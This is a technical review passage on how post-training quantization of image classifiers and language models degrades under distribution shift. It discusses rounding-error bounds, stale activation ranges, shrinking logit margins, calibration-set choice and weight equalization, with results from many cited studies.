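The model is y = Wx, where W is a matrix with h rows. The correct answers are Wx plus some random noise, and a corruption changes the input from x to x + δ. The loss is the mean squared error, and the model quantizes only its weights. The proof assumes that:

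- x is Gaussian with mean zero;
- δ has mean zero and is independent of x;
- the rounding errors are independent of each other and of the corruption, and are spread uniformly over one step, so they average zero.

If the weights lie between −a and a, the step size is 2a / (2ⁿ − 1). An error spread uniformly over one step has a variance of the step squared divided by 12, which is a² / (3(2ⁿ − 1)²). Deng and colleagues then expand the squared error of both models. Every cross term averages zero under the assumptions, and the difference between the two losses is

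gap = h × a² / (3(2ⁿ − 1)²) × (Vx + Vδ)

where Vx is the total variance of the clean inputs and Vδ is the variance that the corruption adds. Their own version has an extra factor, the number of inputs, because they split the trace of a matrix product into a product of two traces. The slip does not affect how the gap depends on n.

The gap is proportional to 1 / (2ⁿ − 1)² even on clean data, where Vδ is zero, so the 2^(−2n) law describes rounding in general. The shift multiplies the gap by 1 + Vδ/Vx, which is the same at every bit-width. For example, a corruption that adds a quarter to the input variance makes the gap 25% larger at both 8 bits and 3 bits. The absolute increase is about 1,300 times larger at 3 bits, but only because the gap on clean data is larger by the same factor.

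Quantization increases the loss on average over many random roundings, but a particular rounding can reduce it. Suppose a model has a single weight of 0.55 that rounds to 0.5, and the clean input x and the corruption δ both have variance 1. The full-precision output is off by 0.55δ, for an expected squared error of 0.3025. The quantized output is off by 0.5δ − 0.05x, for an expected squared error of 0.25 + 0.0025 = 0.2525. Rounding reduces the loss here because the smaller weight passes on less of the corruption. Weights that round up have the opposite effect. The two effects cancel in the average that Deng and colleagues take, but they may not cancel in a deployed network, which has only one set of roundings.

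The assumptions also exclude much of what happens in a real classifier. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so their mean is usually above zero, and a corruption can move it. That movement caused the entire rise from 0.05 to 0.13 in the example above, but the proof sets both means to zero. The model also has no quantized activations, and its loss is squared error, so it has no predicted class to change.

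Cha and colleagues compare the result with their measurements on ViT-B. Going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights multiplies the gap in the formula by 289. Yet in the W4A8 results, where activations keep 8 bits, this step barely affects the network's accuracy on corrupted images, and the same holds with each of the six correction methods they tested. The weight error in this network was evidently so small at 8 bits that even a 289-fold increase hardly affected accuracy.

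### Activation ranges that no longer fit

A static activation range may not fit the activations that a shifted image produces. If a corruption makes the activations larger, the quantizer clips more of them. The 4-bit quantizer from the earlier example covers 0 to 6, so it clips both 7 and 9 to 6, and the next layer receives the same value for both.

If a shift shrinks activations instead, rounding errors become larger relative to the values. A channel whose values span 0 to 3.2 uses nine levels of this quantizer: 0, 0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 3.2. If its values shrink to between 0 and 1.6, it uses only five. The rounding error of each value is still at most 0.2, but that is now 12.5% of the channel's range instead of 6.25%. The full-precision network doesn't have this problem, because floating-point numbers keep roughly the same number of significant digits whether they are large or small.

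Cha and colleagues put a bound on this loss. Let σₛ be a channel's standard deviation on the calibration images, σₜ its standard deviation on the shifted images, and L the number of levels that it uses during calibration. They define the lost resolution, in bits, as

b = log₂(σₛ / σₜ)

If the channel's distribution narrows but keeps its shape, the channel uses at most L × 2^(−b) levels after the shift, so it can carry at most log₂L − b bits of information about the image's class. Halving the spread therefore lowers this limit by one bit, and losing half a bit leaves about 71% of the levels. Most channels probably carry much less information than the limit allows, so the limit does not determine how much accuracy is lost. Cha and colleagues also decline to convert lost bits into accuracy points, because that would require a model of how the classifier weighs its channels.

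They measured b for 21,504 channels in a W6A6 ViT-B on ImageNet-C at severity 5. The channels feed 16 activation quantizers in the last four of the network's 12 blocks. Of these channels, 20.6% lose at least half a bit, 4.8% lose at least one bit, and the worst loses 2.51 bits.

Half of the quantizers come directly after a LayerNorm, an operation that rescales the activations of each image patch to a standard mean and spread. None of the 6,144 channels at these quantizers loses half a bit or more. The other quantizers receive the output of the attention step or the GELU function with no normalization in between, and 28.9% of their 15,360 channels lose half a bit or more.

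Clipping, by contrast, hardly changes. At W6A6, the edges of the range are 5.5 to 18.6 standard deviations from the calibration mean, too far for these corruptions to push many values past them. The share of clipped activations falls slightly, from 0.045% on clean images to 0.035% on corrupted ones. Even at W3A3, where the ranges are much narrower, it falls from 2.7% to 2.4%. In this network, the corruptions mostly shrink the activations. This may not hold for other networks, or for the first eight blocks of this one, where Cha and colleagues did not take these measurements.

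An experiment with their correction method gives some evidence that the lost levels reduce accuracy. The method shifts and rescales each channel toward its calibration statistics before quantizing it. Adding the rescaling to the shift raised accuracy by 2.72 points at the eight quantizers without a LayerNorm and by 1.04 points at the eight with one. The gain was larger where the channels had lost levels, as the bound would suggest. But the second group had lost almost no levels, so rescaling must also help in some other way. The full correction also raised the full-precision network's accuracy on corrupted images by 3.8 points, although that network has no quantization levels to lose.

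Dynamic quantization would avoid stale ranges, but it is slower or uses more memory. *A probabilistic framework for dynamic quantization* (2025) reduces this overhead by estimating each layer's range before running the layer, and reports robustness to distribution shift and accuracy comparable to that of ordinary dynamic quantization. Updating the ranges in this way would prevent most clipping and would help if a whole layer shrank uniformly. It would help less with the losses in ViT-B, because the channels shrink by different amounts but share a single step. Cha and colleagues point out that no single scale can restore all of them.

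### Smaller margins

A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest one. The logit margin is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. A small error in the scores can change the prediction only when the margin is small. Suppose a clear photograph of a dog scores 8.0 for "dog" and 6.2 for "wolf", and a foggy version scores 5.1 and 4.7. If quantization lowers the "dog" score by 0.6 relative to "wolf", the clear image is still classified as a dog, with a margin of 1.2, but the foggy image is misclassified as a wolf.

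If quantization changes every score by at most ε, the top class is certain to stay on top only if its margin is at least 2ε, because the top score could fall by ε while the runner-up's rises by ε (Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues, 2026, *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*). With a smaller margin, the top class could change but won't necessarily, since the errors may go the other way or move both scores together.

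Zhou and colleagues' experiments show how much the margin between the best and second-best result matters even when the images do not change. They used the same fine-tuned ViT-B/16 networks, with 4-bit weights, for two tasks. In classification, quantization changed the network's answer on 6.2% of the images. When the network had to find the most similar image in a collection, quantization changed its top result for 45.5% of the queries. The score errors were similar in the two tasks, but the margins were much smaller in the search task.

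They also divided the margin by 2ε for 2,118 combinations of model, task, quantizer and bit-width, and compared the median ratio with the share of top answers that changed. The rank correlation was −0.88, where −1 would mean that a higher ratio always goes with fewer changes. The margin alone gave −0.58 and the error alone 0.05. The error alone may have correlated weakly partly because scores have different scales, since the cosine similarities used for searching cannot exceed 1 and logits can. These experiments compare tasks rather than clean and corrupted images, so they support the margin argument but don't show that corruption shrinks margins.

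Cha and colleagues tested that directly. On the images from their accuracy tests, the margin of the full-precision ViT-B fell 46%, from 3.78 on clean images to 2.05 on corrupted ones. They also measured the total rounding error at the same 16 activation quantizers and counted harmful flips, which are images that the full-precision network classifies correctly and the quantized network does not. The last two columns show harmful flips divided by full-precision accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions that quantization turns into errors.

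| ViT-B | Rounding error, clean | Rounding error, corrupted | Harmful flips, clean | Harmful flips, corrupted | Correct predictions lost, clean | Correct predictions lost, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W8A8 | 2,404 | 2,457 | 1.08% | 3.82% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| W6A6 | 6,773 | 6,600 | 3.50% | 11.79% | 4.2% | 21.2% |
| W4A4 | 12,384 | 11,992 | 3.18% | 11.86% | 3.8% | 21.3% |
| W3A3 | 17,436 | 17,233 | 10.18% | 29.70% | 12.1% | 53.4% |

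The rounding error changes by no more than 3.2% between clean and corrupted images, but harmful flips, where quantization makes a correct prediction wrong, roughly triple or more at every bit-width. At W3A3 (3-bit weights and activations), quantization makes about one in eight correct predictions wrong on clean images and more than half on corrupted ones. Corruption reduces the prediction margins, and the larger errors at lower bit-widths exceed more of these reduced margins, so the extra loss on corrupted images grows as precision falls.

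Quantization also corrects some wrong predictions by accident. It corrects the predictions on between 2.5% and 3.9% of corrupted images, depending on the bit-width. This share is the difference between the harmful flips and the accuracy loss. At W8A8, the corrections offset about two thirds of the harmful flips, so accuracy falls by only 1.2 points. At W3A3, they offset less than a tenth.

Smaller margins do not always produce a positive extra loss, because corruption also leaves fewer correct predictions for quantization to destroy. If a corruption is so severe that the full-precision network gets almost everything wrong, quantization can lower accuracy by only a few points, however small the margins are. The extra loss is positive when the share of correct predictions that quantization destroys rises enough to outweigh the drop in their number. In ViT-B at W3A3, that share more than quadruples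 while the number of correct predictions falls by a third.

The main gap in this evidence is that Cha and colleagues measured rounding error in the last four blocks, while the margin argument depends on the error in the final scores. Errors from earlier blocks may affect the scores more. When they added small disturbances to clean activations, those entering the first four blocks changed the scores about 4.4 times as much as those entering the last four. So constant rounding error in the late blocks does not prove that the score error is constant.

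### Does the rounding error itself grow?

Xiao and colleagues instead argue in TTAQ that a shift makes the calibrated ranges inaccurate, which increases the quantization error, and that this error accumulates from layer to layer. Their evidence is a plot and a table of accuracy results.

The plot shows that the distribution of activations in ten channels of ResNet-18's first convolutional layer changes clearly under shift. The quantization ranges therefore come from the wrong data, but the plot does not measure how much rounding or clipping error results.

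The table gives the classification error of ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C after either of two methods, TENT and EATA, has adjusted the network to the incoming images. Xiao and colleagues subtract the loss on clean data from the loss under shift and list the remaining "extra error" as 1.87 to 2.83 points. These figures do not all follow from the error rates printed beside them, which give the following:

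| ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C | Loss under shift | Clean loss | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT, W4A4 | 6.00 | 4.03 | 1.97 |
| TENT, W2A4 | 11.17 | 10.00 | 1.17 |
| EATA, W4A4 | 6.90 | 4.03 | 2.87 |
| EATA, W2A4 | 12.22 | 10.00 | 2.22 |

The extra loss occurs in all four cases, but it is a count of additional mistakes, which could come either from growing rounding errors or from shrinking margins with constant rounding errors. With both methods, the extra loss is also smaller with 2-bit weights than with 4-bit weights, which is hard to explain if coarser quantization lets more error build up.

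Cha and colleagues measured the rounding error itself, so their evidence is more direct. Both accounts may still be right about their own networks. Xiao and colleagues looked at the first layer of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, whereas Cha and colleagues looked at the last blocks of a transformer. Activations could grow past their range in one network and shrink in the other.

The disagreement also comes partly from what "quantization error" means. When a channel shrinks, its absolute rounding error stays about the same but becomes larger relative to the signal. Cha and colleagues found that corruption lowers the ratio of signal to rounding noise in the late blocks by 0.53 decibels, or about 13% more noise for the same signal. That figure is for all the channels together, and the changes are much larger in the channels that lose a bit or more. The relative error therefore grows under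 shift, as TTAQ's account implies, although the absolute error does not.

### Extra loss without quantized activations

Frozen activation ranges cannot be the only cause. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues quantized only the weights of a DeiT-S, so it had no activation ranges that could become outdated, but its accuracy loss from quantization still grew with the severity of the corruption. The remaining possible causes are the weight errors, the inputs that multiply them, and the margins.

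Quantization reduces DeiT-S's accuracy more under lowered contrast than under any other corruption, which suggests that smaller margins matter more here than larger inputs. Lowering contrast moves every pixel closer to the image's average, so the inputs to the first layer vary less, and the variance part of the weight error should shrink there. But a low-contrast image probably also gives the network weaker evidence for any class, so a modest weight error is enough to change the prediction. Later layers complicate this explanation, because each LayerNorm scales weak signals back up along with any error they already contain.

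Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues trace the accuracy loss to the features, the activations just before the final classification layer. They trained one small correction on the final scores and another on the features, and tested both on PACS sketches, where quantization had lowered accuracy by 4.02 points. The feature correction recovered 1.17 points and the score correction recovered none. They conclude that reweighting the scores cannot undo the loss. But accuracy was 64.57% both with and without the score correction, so that correction may have learned to change nothing.

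A more direct test would run the full-precision and weight-only quantized networks on the same clean and corrupted images and record both the margin and the error in the final scores. If the score error stayed constant while the margin fell, the smaller margin would explain the extra loss. If the score error also grew, larger inputs or stronger amplification in later layers would explain part of the loss.

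## The choice of calibration data

Static activation ranges come from the calibration images, so choosing better images can help prevent stale ranges. This can't remove all of the extra accuracy loss, because DeiT-S with 4-bit weights lost accuracy under corruption even though its quantizer used only the weights. But many methods use the calibration set for more than the ranges, and a poor set can lower accuracy on ordinary images too.

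### What the calibration set decides

A poor calibration set can make the activation ranges too wide or too narrow. Under the min-max rule, a single image of pure noise can widen a range and make rounding coarser for every ordinary photograph. A set of dim images can produce a range so narrow that it clips the activations of brighter images.

Some methods also use the calibration images to decide whether each weight rounds up or down. Suppose the step size is 1 and a filter has two weights of 0.4, whose inputs are equal in every calibration image. When both inputs are x, the correct output is 0.8x. Rounding both weights to the nearest integer gives 0, an error of 0.8x, so the method rounds one up to 1 and cuts the error to 0.2x. If a later image activates only that weight's input, the output is x instead of 0.4x, an error of 0.6x, whereas rounding to the nearest integer would have left an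 error of 0.4x.

Mixed-precision methods also use the calibration images to decide how many bits each layer gets. They estimate how much each layer's rounding disturbs the network's output and give more bits to the layers whose rounding disturbs it most. Corrupted calibration images can change this ranking, so a sensitive layer may get only 3 bits for every image the network later processes.

### Average and per-class accuracy

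In *Benchmarking the Reliability of Post-training Quantization*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how much these choices depend on the calibration set. They quantized four ResNets for CIFAR-10, six convolutional networks for ImageNet, and the object detector YOLOv5. They repeated each quantization 50 times with a new random calibration set and recorded per-class and average accuracy. The test images were all ordinary, so the benchmark measures the damage from a poor calibration set, not accuracy on foggy or noisy images.

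They altered the calibration set in three ways:

- They replaced 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the images with randomly generated noise. Average accuracy fell as the share of noise rose, but some classes fell much further than the average and others hardly changed.
- They drew half of the images from a single class. The average changed only slightly, while individual classes moved a lot. Extra images of a class did not reliably raise accuracy on that class.
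- They varied the number of images from 1 to 1,024. MobileNetV2 at W6A6 averaged 70.0% with a single image and 70.2% with 32 or more. The standard deviation between runs fell from 0.38 to 0.06 points with 32 images and then stopped falling.

For single classes, more calibration images helped less. Accuracy on one ImageNet class had a standard deviation of 2.71 points with one calibration image and 2.77 with 1,024. Each ImageNet class has only 50 test images, so 2.77 points is between one and two images. Average accuracy also varies less than the accuracies of single classes because their variations partly cancel out. On CIFAR-10, with 1,024 calibration images, the accuracies of the ten classes have standard deviations of 0.36 to 0.77 points. If they varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.16, close to the 0.17 that Yuan and colleagues measured.

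Other settings produce class differences too large to be due to chance. When MobileNetV2 goes from W8A8 to W6A6, its average accuracy falls by 1.8 points, but one class falls from 94.0% to 85.6% and another rises from 62.0% to 65.7%. The rule for choosing ranges can matter far more. For a ResNet-44 at W4A4 on CIFAR-10, average accuracy is 87.3% when minimizing the mean squared error and 62.6% with min-max. Min-max lowers one class from 77.4% to 27.3% but another only from 88.3% to 88.2%.

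Yuan and colleagues also compared a simple search over step sizes with AdaRound, BRECQ and QDrop, which tune the rounding by gradient descent on the calibration images. They conclude that the tuned methods may be less reliable despite their better averages. Their own figures for MobileNetV2 at W6A6 give only partial support:

| Method | Average | A class that lost | A class that gained | Lowest of the ten classes listed |
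|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over step sizes | 70.2% | 70.6% | 74.3% | 60.6% |
| AdaRound | 72.0% | 67.2% | 81.9% | 63.8% |
| BRECQ | 72.1% | 69.2% | 79.7% | 61.1% |
| QDrop | 72.1% | 68.8% | 80.6% | 60.6% |

Tuning makes some classes worse, but the lowest accuracy among the listed classes never falls. On CIFAR-10, it rises by 2.4 to 5.4 points. So the tuned methods spread the accuracy loss differently across classes, and the evidence that they harm the worst class is weak. But the ImageNet figures cover only ten of the 1,000 classes, and the worst-hit classes could be among the others.

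The abstract also lists data augmentation among the factors studied, but the experiments do not include it.

### Calibrating on images from another source

*Gradient-Based Post-Training Quantization* (Yvinec, Dapogny and Bailly, 2023) tested augmentation by altering the activations during tuning. Randomly deleting some activations, cutting out regions or blending two examples changed average accuracy by less than 2 points. Adding noise lowered accuracy by about 6 points for ResNet-50 and about 3 for MobileNetV2, but made almost no difference for ViT-B/16.

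Their main experiment replaced the 1,024 calibration images. They compared ImageNet training images with unaltered photographs that tend to fool classifiers, photographs from outside ImageNet's distribution, handwritten digits (MNIST) and white noise. The networks had 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations, except MobileNetV2, which had 8-bit activations. The table gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images:

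| Network and method | Training images | Photographs that fool classifiers | Out-of-distribution photographs | Digits | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, AdaRound | 61.3% | 64.2% | 66.0% | 18.1% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, BRECQ | 63.6% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 20.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNetV2, AdaRound | 65.3% | 67.1% | 67.1% | 37.5% | 33.5% |
| MobileNetV2, BRECQ | 50.1% | 51.9% | 51.9% | 22.1% | 18.1% |
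| ViT-B/16, AdaRound | 31.3% | 27.3% | 26.7% | 12.8% | 30.0% |
| ViT-B/16, BRECQ | 58.0% | 54.2% | 53.0% | 39.3% | 56.4% |

The convolutional networks do better when calibrated on unusual photographs than on training images. ResNet-50 gains up to 4.8 points this way, compared with at most 1.6 points from calibration on the ImageNet test images. Yvinec and colleagues suggest that harder examples are more useful for tuning, which would also explain why similarity to the test images is not the only thing that matters.

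Their conclusion that these methods are robust to the choice of calibration set is too broad. ViT-B/16 loses between 3.7 and 4.9 points with the unusual photographs and, oddly, less than 2 with white noise. Images that are not photographs ruin the accuracy of the convolutional networks at these bit-widths. Precision also matters, since a ResNet with 8-bit activations lost only 1.2 points when tuned by AdaRound on such extreme images.

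Yvinec and colleagues' results are compatible with the benchmark by Yuan and colleagues because Yvinec and colleagues report only average accuracy, which Yuan and colleagues also found to be fairly stable. If nine classes out of ten each gained half a point and the tenth lost 4.5, the average would not change, and only per-class accuracy would show the loss. The calibration sets also differ, since Yuan and colleagues added noise images and Yvinec and colleagues got their good results with photographs. Neither group measured per-class accuracy after calibration on unusual photographs.

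Earlier evidence also suggests that the source of the images matters less than one might expect. Yu, Yang and Shi (2021), in *Is In-Domain Data Really Needed?*, calibrated networks for 10 tasks on 13 datasets, including X-ray, satellite and ultrasound images, and found that accuracy was surprisingly stable. Accuracy was better when the calibration domain and the original domain had similar Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of channels are active together. A developer without access to the training data could use this similarity to choose among substitutes. Synthetic images are another option. *Joint Post-Training Quantization of Vision Transformers with Learned Prompt-Guided Data Generation* (2026) reports that images from a diffusion model work as well as real ones.

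The number of calibration images can matter more for larger systems. *PTQ4SAM3* (2026) quantizes a model that outlines objects in images and video. The quantized model's precision on one W4A8 image task was 65.4% with 8 images, 70.2% with 32 and 72.5% with 1,024.

### Corrupted images and the allocation of bits

A method that allocates bits can fail badly when its calibration images are corrupted. Houache, Traonmilin and Aujol (2026) tested this in *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization*, using DRUNet, a network that removes noise from photographs. They divided its 64 convolutional layers into 36 blocks and set an average budget of 4 bits per weight, leaving activations at full precision. Each method chose its allocation using 256 images of faces. In one experiment they set half of the pixels in these images to zero, and in another 90%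 of the colour values. The test images stayed the same throughout.

The output's peak signal-to-noise ratio is 34.66 dB at full precision and 28.98 dB with 4 bits in every layer. Higher is better, and a loss of 5 dB means roughly three times the squared error.

| Method and budget | Clean calibration | Half the pixels zeroed | 90% of colour values zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houache and colleagues, 4 bits | 34.40 | 34.43 | 34.43 |
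| CLADO, 4 bits | 34.41 | 27.82 | 28.93 |
| OMPQ, 4 bits | 32.59 | 32.59 | 32.58 |
| AIMET, 5 bits | 34.63 | 34.53 | 34.51 |

With clean calibration images, CLADO recovers almost all of the quality that uniform 4-bit weights lose. With corrupted images, it does worse than the uniform allocation. The other three methods change by about 0.1 dB or less.

The difference probably comes from what each method measures. CLADO estimates how the errors of each pair of layers interact, and those interactions evidently change when most of the image is missing. The rank correlation between its clean and corrupted allocations is 0.06 in the first test and 0.31 in the second. Houache and colleagues score each block separately, and their correlations are 0.96 and 0.99. They run the full-precision network once on each calibration image and compute how much output error rounding would add in each layer of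 a block. The score is the mean of this error over the images plus about 4.5 times its standard deviation. The method starts every block at 8 bits, then repeatedly lowers the block whose score rises least per bit saved until the network fits the budget. Different images change the scores but barely change the order of the blocks.

CLADO could choose only 3, 4 or 8 bits, while the new method could choose any width from 3 to 8. When both were restricted to the same three widths, a gap of more than 5 dB remained. The experiment covers one kind of task and deletes far more of each image than fog or sensor noise would, so it shows that this failure is possible but not that it is typical.

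### Calibrating on the corruptions expected in use

If a camera will produce noisy images, an engineer could include noisy images in the calibration set. Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) tried this in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, using TensorRT to convert five sizes of the YOLO12 object detector to 8 bits. One calibration set had 1,000 clean photographs, and the other had an even mix of clean and degraded ones. They tested the detectors on photographs with noise, blur, low contrast and JPEG compression.

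The two sets gave nearly the same results for the two smallest detectors. Under light noise, the mixed set cost the medium detector about 2 points of mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, and gained the large one about 3. Only the extra-large detector seemed to benefit consistently. Karimov and colleagues report smaller relative drops for it, but the mixed set also lowered its score on clean photographs. Reducing each clean score by its reported percentage drop gives the actual scores:

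| Extra-large YOLO12 | Full precision | 8 bits, clean calibration | 8 bits, mixed calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 55.1 | 52.0 | 50.3 |
| Medium blur | 48.6 | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| Light noise | 49.0 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| Medium noise | 40.1 | 34.0 | 36.2 |
| Mixed degradations | 52.8 | 48.0 | 48.0 |

The mixed set does not change the score in three of the four degraded tests, and the relative drop shrinks in those tests only because the clean score is lower. In the fourth, medium noise, the score itself rises by 2.2 points.

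One reason for the small effect could be that the mixed set still contains many clean images. If a corruption shrinks the activations, as it did in the late blocks of ViT-B, the largest values still come from the clean images and the range hardly changes. Calibrating on degraded images alone might have a larger effect, but would probably reduce accuracy more on clean ones, because the same fixed range is used for both.

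### Calibration text for language models

Studies of language models have examined in more detail what calibration data should contain. Developers often quantize only the weights of these models, to 4 bits, but two common methods for doing this still need calibration text. GPTQ rounds the weights one column at a time and uses activations from the text to adjust the remaining weights to compensate for the rounding error. AWQ uses the text to find the largest activations and protects the weights that multiply them.

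He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, calibrated 4-bit models on text about different subjects. For LLaMA3-8B with GPTQ, the accuracies were:

| Calibration text | Commonsense | Mathematics | Code | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 65.23% | 31.22% | 34.83% | 43.76% |
| Commonsense questions | 68.75% | 28.36% | 31.42% | 42.84% |
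| Mathematics questions | 63.21% | 36.92% | 32.18% | 44.10% |
| Code questions | 62.84% | 29.75% | 39.26% | 43.95% |

Calibrating on one subject raises the score on that subject by 3.5 to 5.7 points and lowers the scores on the other two, while the average changes by less than a point. The image classifiers show the same pattern across classes. Some of these differences may be due to chance, however. In another test, the code score of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 57.67% to 34.03% when the calibration set grew from 16 to 128 samples, a larger change than any produced by the choice of subject.

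The language of the calibration text also matters. *Calibrating Beyond English* (Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett, 2026) varied the language while keeping the amount of text constant. Calibrating on other languages or a mixture usually lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, on test text in ten languages. The gains reached 3.52 points with GPTQ and were smaller with AWQ. Swahili did worse than English with GPTQ, and French did worse with AWQ. Chimoto and colleagues attribute both failures to activation ranges narrower than those that occur in use. Gains on tests of knowledge and reasoning were small. On one test, the model scored 50.45% when calibrated on a mixture of 112 languages and 48.90% when calibrated on English, with a standard error of about 1.1 points on each score.

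*Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs* (2024) presents the opposite view, based on tests of six models. The quantizer may explain part of the disagreement. In *LoopQuant* (2026), a W4A4 method, increasing the number of samples from 32 to 512 changed perplexity by less than 0.05, but switching the calibration text from Wikipedia to web pages lowered perplexity on web pages from 14.00 to 11.86. A similar switch had only a small effect in *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* (2026), whose quantizer spaces its levels at fixed powers of two and takes only the scale from the data.

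Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, explain why no single calibration set suits every use. They mix generic text with questions on which the full-precision model has a small margin between its top two answers. Let r be the share of small-margin questions in the calibration set and θ their share in use. If the quantization loss on each example lies between 0 and 1 and the two kinds of text do not overlap, the average loss in use differs from the average loss on the calibration set by at most |θ − r|, which is 0.5 when r = 0.75 and θ = 0.25. Across eight models, a mixture with 75% small-margin questions best preserved decisions about whether a question can be answered, while mixtures with fewer of them were better for ordinary multiple-choice questions.

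Their bound is a special case of a general one, in which the two averages differ by at most the total variation distance between the calibration data and the data in use. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Clean and heavily fogged photographs hardly overlap, so the distance is close to 1 and the bound puts almost no limit on the loss on the fogged ones.

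## Weight normalization before rounding

No calibration set covers every corruption a camera might produce. But the weights are the same for every image, so an engineer can make them easier to round without using any images. Several methods rescale, shift or reshape the weights before quantization. Most aim to help the model tolerate quantization on clean data. TTAQ, published in December 2024, applies the idea to shifted inputs.

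### Uneven channels and long tails

MobileNetV2 is the best-known failure. *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* reports that with 8-bit weights and one step size per layer, its accuracy falls from 71.9% to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues, 2019) found the same drop, from 71.72% to 0.12%, and traced it to filters whose weights differ greatly in size.

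Suppose one filter has weights between −128 and 128, and another between −0.5 and 0.5. A single 8-bit quantizer that covers both has a step size of about 1, so it rounds every weight in the second filter to zero. MobileNetV2 is especially vulnerable because it uses depthwise layers, in which each filter is applied to a single input channel and has only nine weights. ResNet-18 has no such layers and loses only half a point of accuracy under the same quantizer. The 2021 white paper measured an accuracy gap of only 0.31 points between per-tensor and per-channel 8-bit weights on MobileNetV2, probably because the network had already been equalized before that test.

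Giving each filter its own step size accounts for differences between filters, but a single filter can also have a long tail, with most weights near zero and a few far away. If one weight of 1.5 forces a 4-bit range of −1.5 to 1.5, the step size is 0.2 and every weight smaller than 0.1 in magnitude becomes zero. A narrower range would clip the large weight. Li, Dong and Wang (2019), in *Additive Powers-of-Two Quantization*, note that careless clipping can badly damage a network even when outliers make up only 1–2% of a layer's weights.

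### Equalization and bias correction

Nagel and colleagues equalize the filters by using a property of ReLU: multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. One can therefore divide a filter's weights by s and multiply the next layer's weights for that channel by s, and the full-precision network gives the same output. If the two sets of weights have ranges r₁ and r₂, they choose

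s = √(r₁r₂) / r₂

which gives both sets the range √(r₁r₂). With r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 8, s is 0.25 and both ranges become 2. The method repeats this for connected pairs of layers until the ranges stop changing. Meller, Finkelstein and colleagues (2019), in *Same, Same But Different*, proposed a similar method, which enlarges each channel towards the largest one in its layer.

| MobileNetV2 on ImageNet, 8 bits, results of Nagel and colleagues | Accuracy |
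|---|---|
| One step size per layer, no correction | 0.12% |
| Bias correction only | 52.02% |
| Equalization | 69.91% |
| Equalization and bias absorption | 70.92% |
| Equalization, bias absorption and bias correction | 71.19% |
| Separate step size per filter | 70.65% |

Equalization can enlarge the constant that a layer adds to a channel, which widens the activation range. To counter this, Nagel and colleagues use bias absorption, which subtracts part of that constant, c, before the ReLU and compensates in the next layer. This leaves the output unchanged only for values above c. They set c three standard deviations below the channel's mean, so that 0.135% of values on clean data fall below it if the distribution is normal. They take the mean and standard deviation from batch normalization, a layer that brings each channel to a learned mean and spread. If a corruption lowered the mean by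 one standard deviation, about 2.3% of values would fall below c.

Bias correction, the constant that removes the average output error, matters most in depthwise filters, where nine rounding errors have little chance to cancel. It depends on the expected inputs, which Nagel and colleagues also calculate without images. If a channel has mean β and standard deviation γ before the ReLU, its mean afterwards is

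γφ(β/γ) + βΦ(β/γ)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. With β = 0 and γ = 1, the mean is 0.40. A shift that raised β to 0.5 would raise it to 0.70, so this correction goes out of date just as one based on calibration images does.

Equalization is also harder to apply to networks that use ReLU6, such as MobileNetV2. ReLU6 cuts activations off at 6, and after rescaling, each channel would need its own cut-off. Nagel and colleagues replace it with ordinary ReLU and lose 0.02 points of accuracy in full precision. When Oh, Lee and colleagues (2020) made the same replacement in differently trained networks, in *Weight Equalizing Shift Scaler-Coupled Post-training Quantization*, accuracy fell from 70.60% to 55.45% for MobileNetV1 and from 71.87% to 64.90% for MobileNetV2. Their method keeps ReLU6 by multiplying each filter by a power of two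 before rounding and undoing this before the activation function. The exponent takes 4 bits per filter, and the quantized MobileNets reach between 69.78% and 70.96%.

*Post training 4-bit quantization of convolutional networks for rapid-deployment* (Banner, Nahshan and Soudry, 2018) corrects the weights after rounding. Rounding changes the mean and spread of each filter's weights, so the method shifts and rescales the rounded weights to compensate. Hardware that stores a scale and an offset for each filter can include both adjustments in those values. Across six ImageNet networks, the correction improved the 4-bit baseline by 6.0% on average.

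### Reshaping the weights during training

Training can change the shape of a filter's weight distribution. Equalization multiplies all the filter's weights by the same number, so it leaves the shape unchanged and can't shorten the tail.

Cai and Li (2019), in *Weight Normalization based Quantization for Deep Neural Network Compression*, divide each filter by its largest absolute weight, quantize it and multiply the result by the same number. The division and multiplication cancel, so the quantized weights are unchanged, but the training gradient differs because the software treats the final multiplier as a constant. This pulls the largest weight towards zero at each step, which gradually shrinks the tail of the weight distribution. With 2-bit weights, a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 reached 67.42% accuracy, compared with 66.53% for the same quantizer without normalization and 68.98% in full precision.

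During training, Li and colleagues subtract the mean of a whole layer's weights from each weight and divide by their standard deviation, to keep the proportion of clipped weights steady while the network learns its clipping range.

Shkolnik and colleagues penalize tails directly, through the kurtosis of each layer's weights:

kurtosis = E[((w − mean) / standard deviation)⁴]

Kurtosis is 6 for the sharply peaked Laplace distribution, 3 for a normal distribution and 1.8 for a uniform one. KURE adds the squared difference between the weights' kurtosis and 1.8 to the training loss. For a ResNet-50 with 2-bit weights and full-precision activations, this raised accuracy after post-training quantization from 10.3% to 64.2%.

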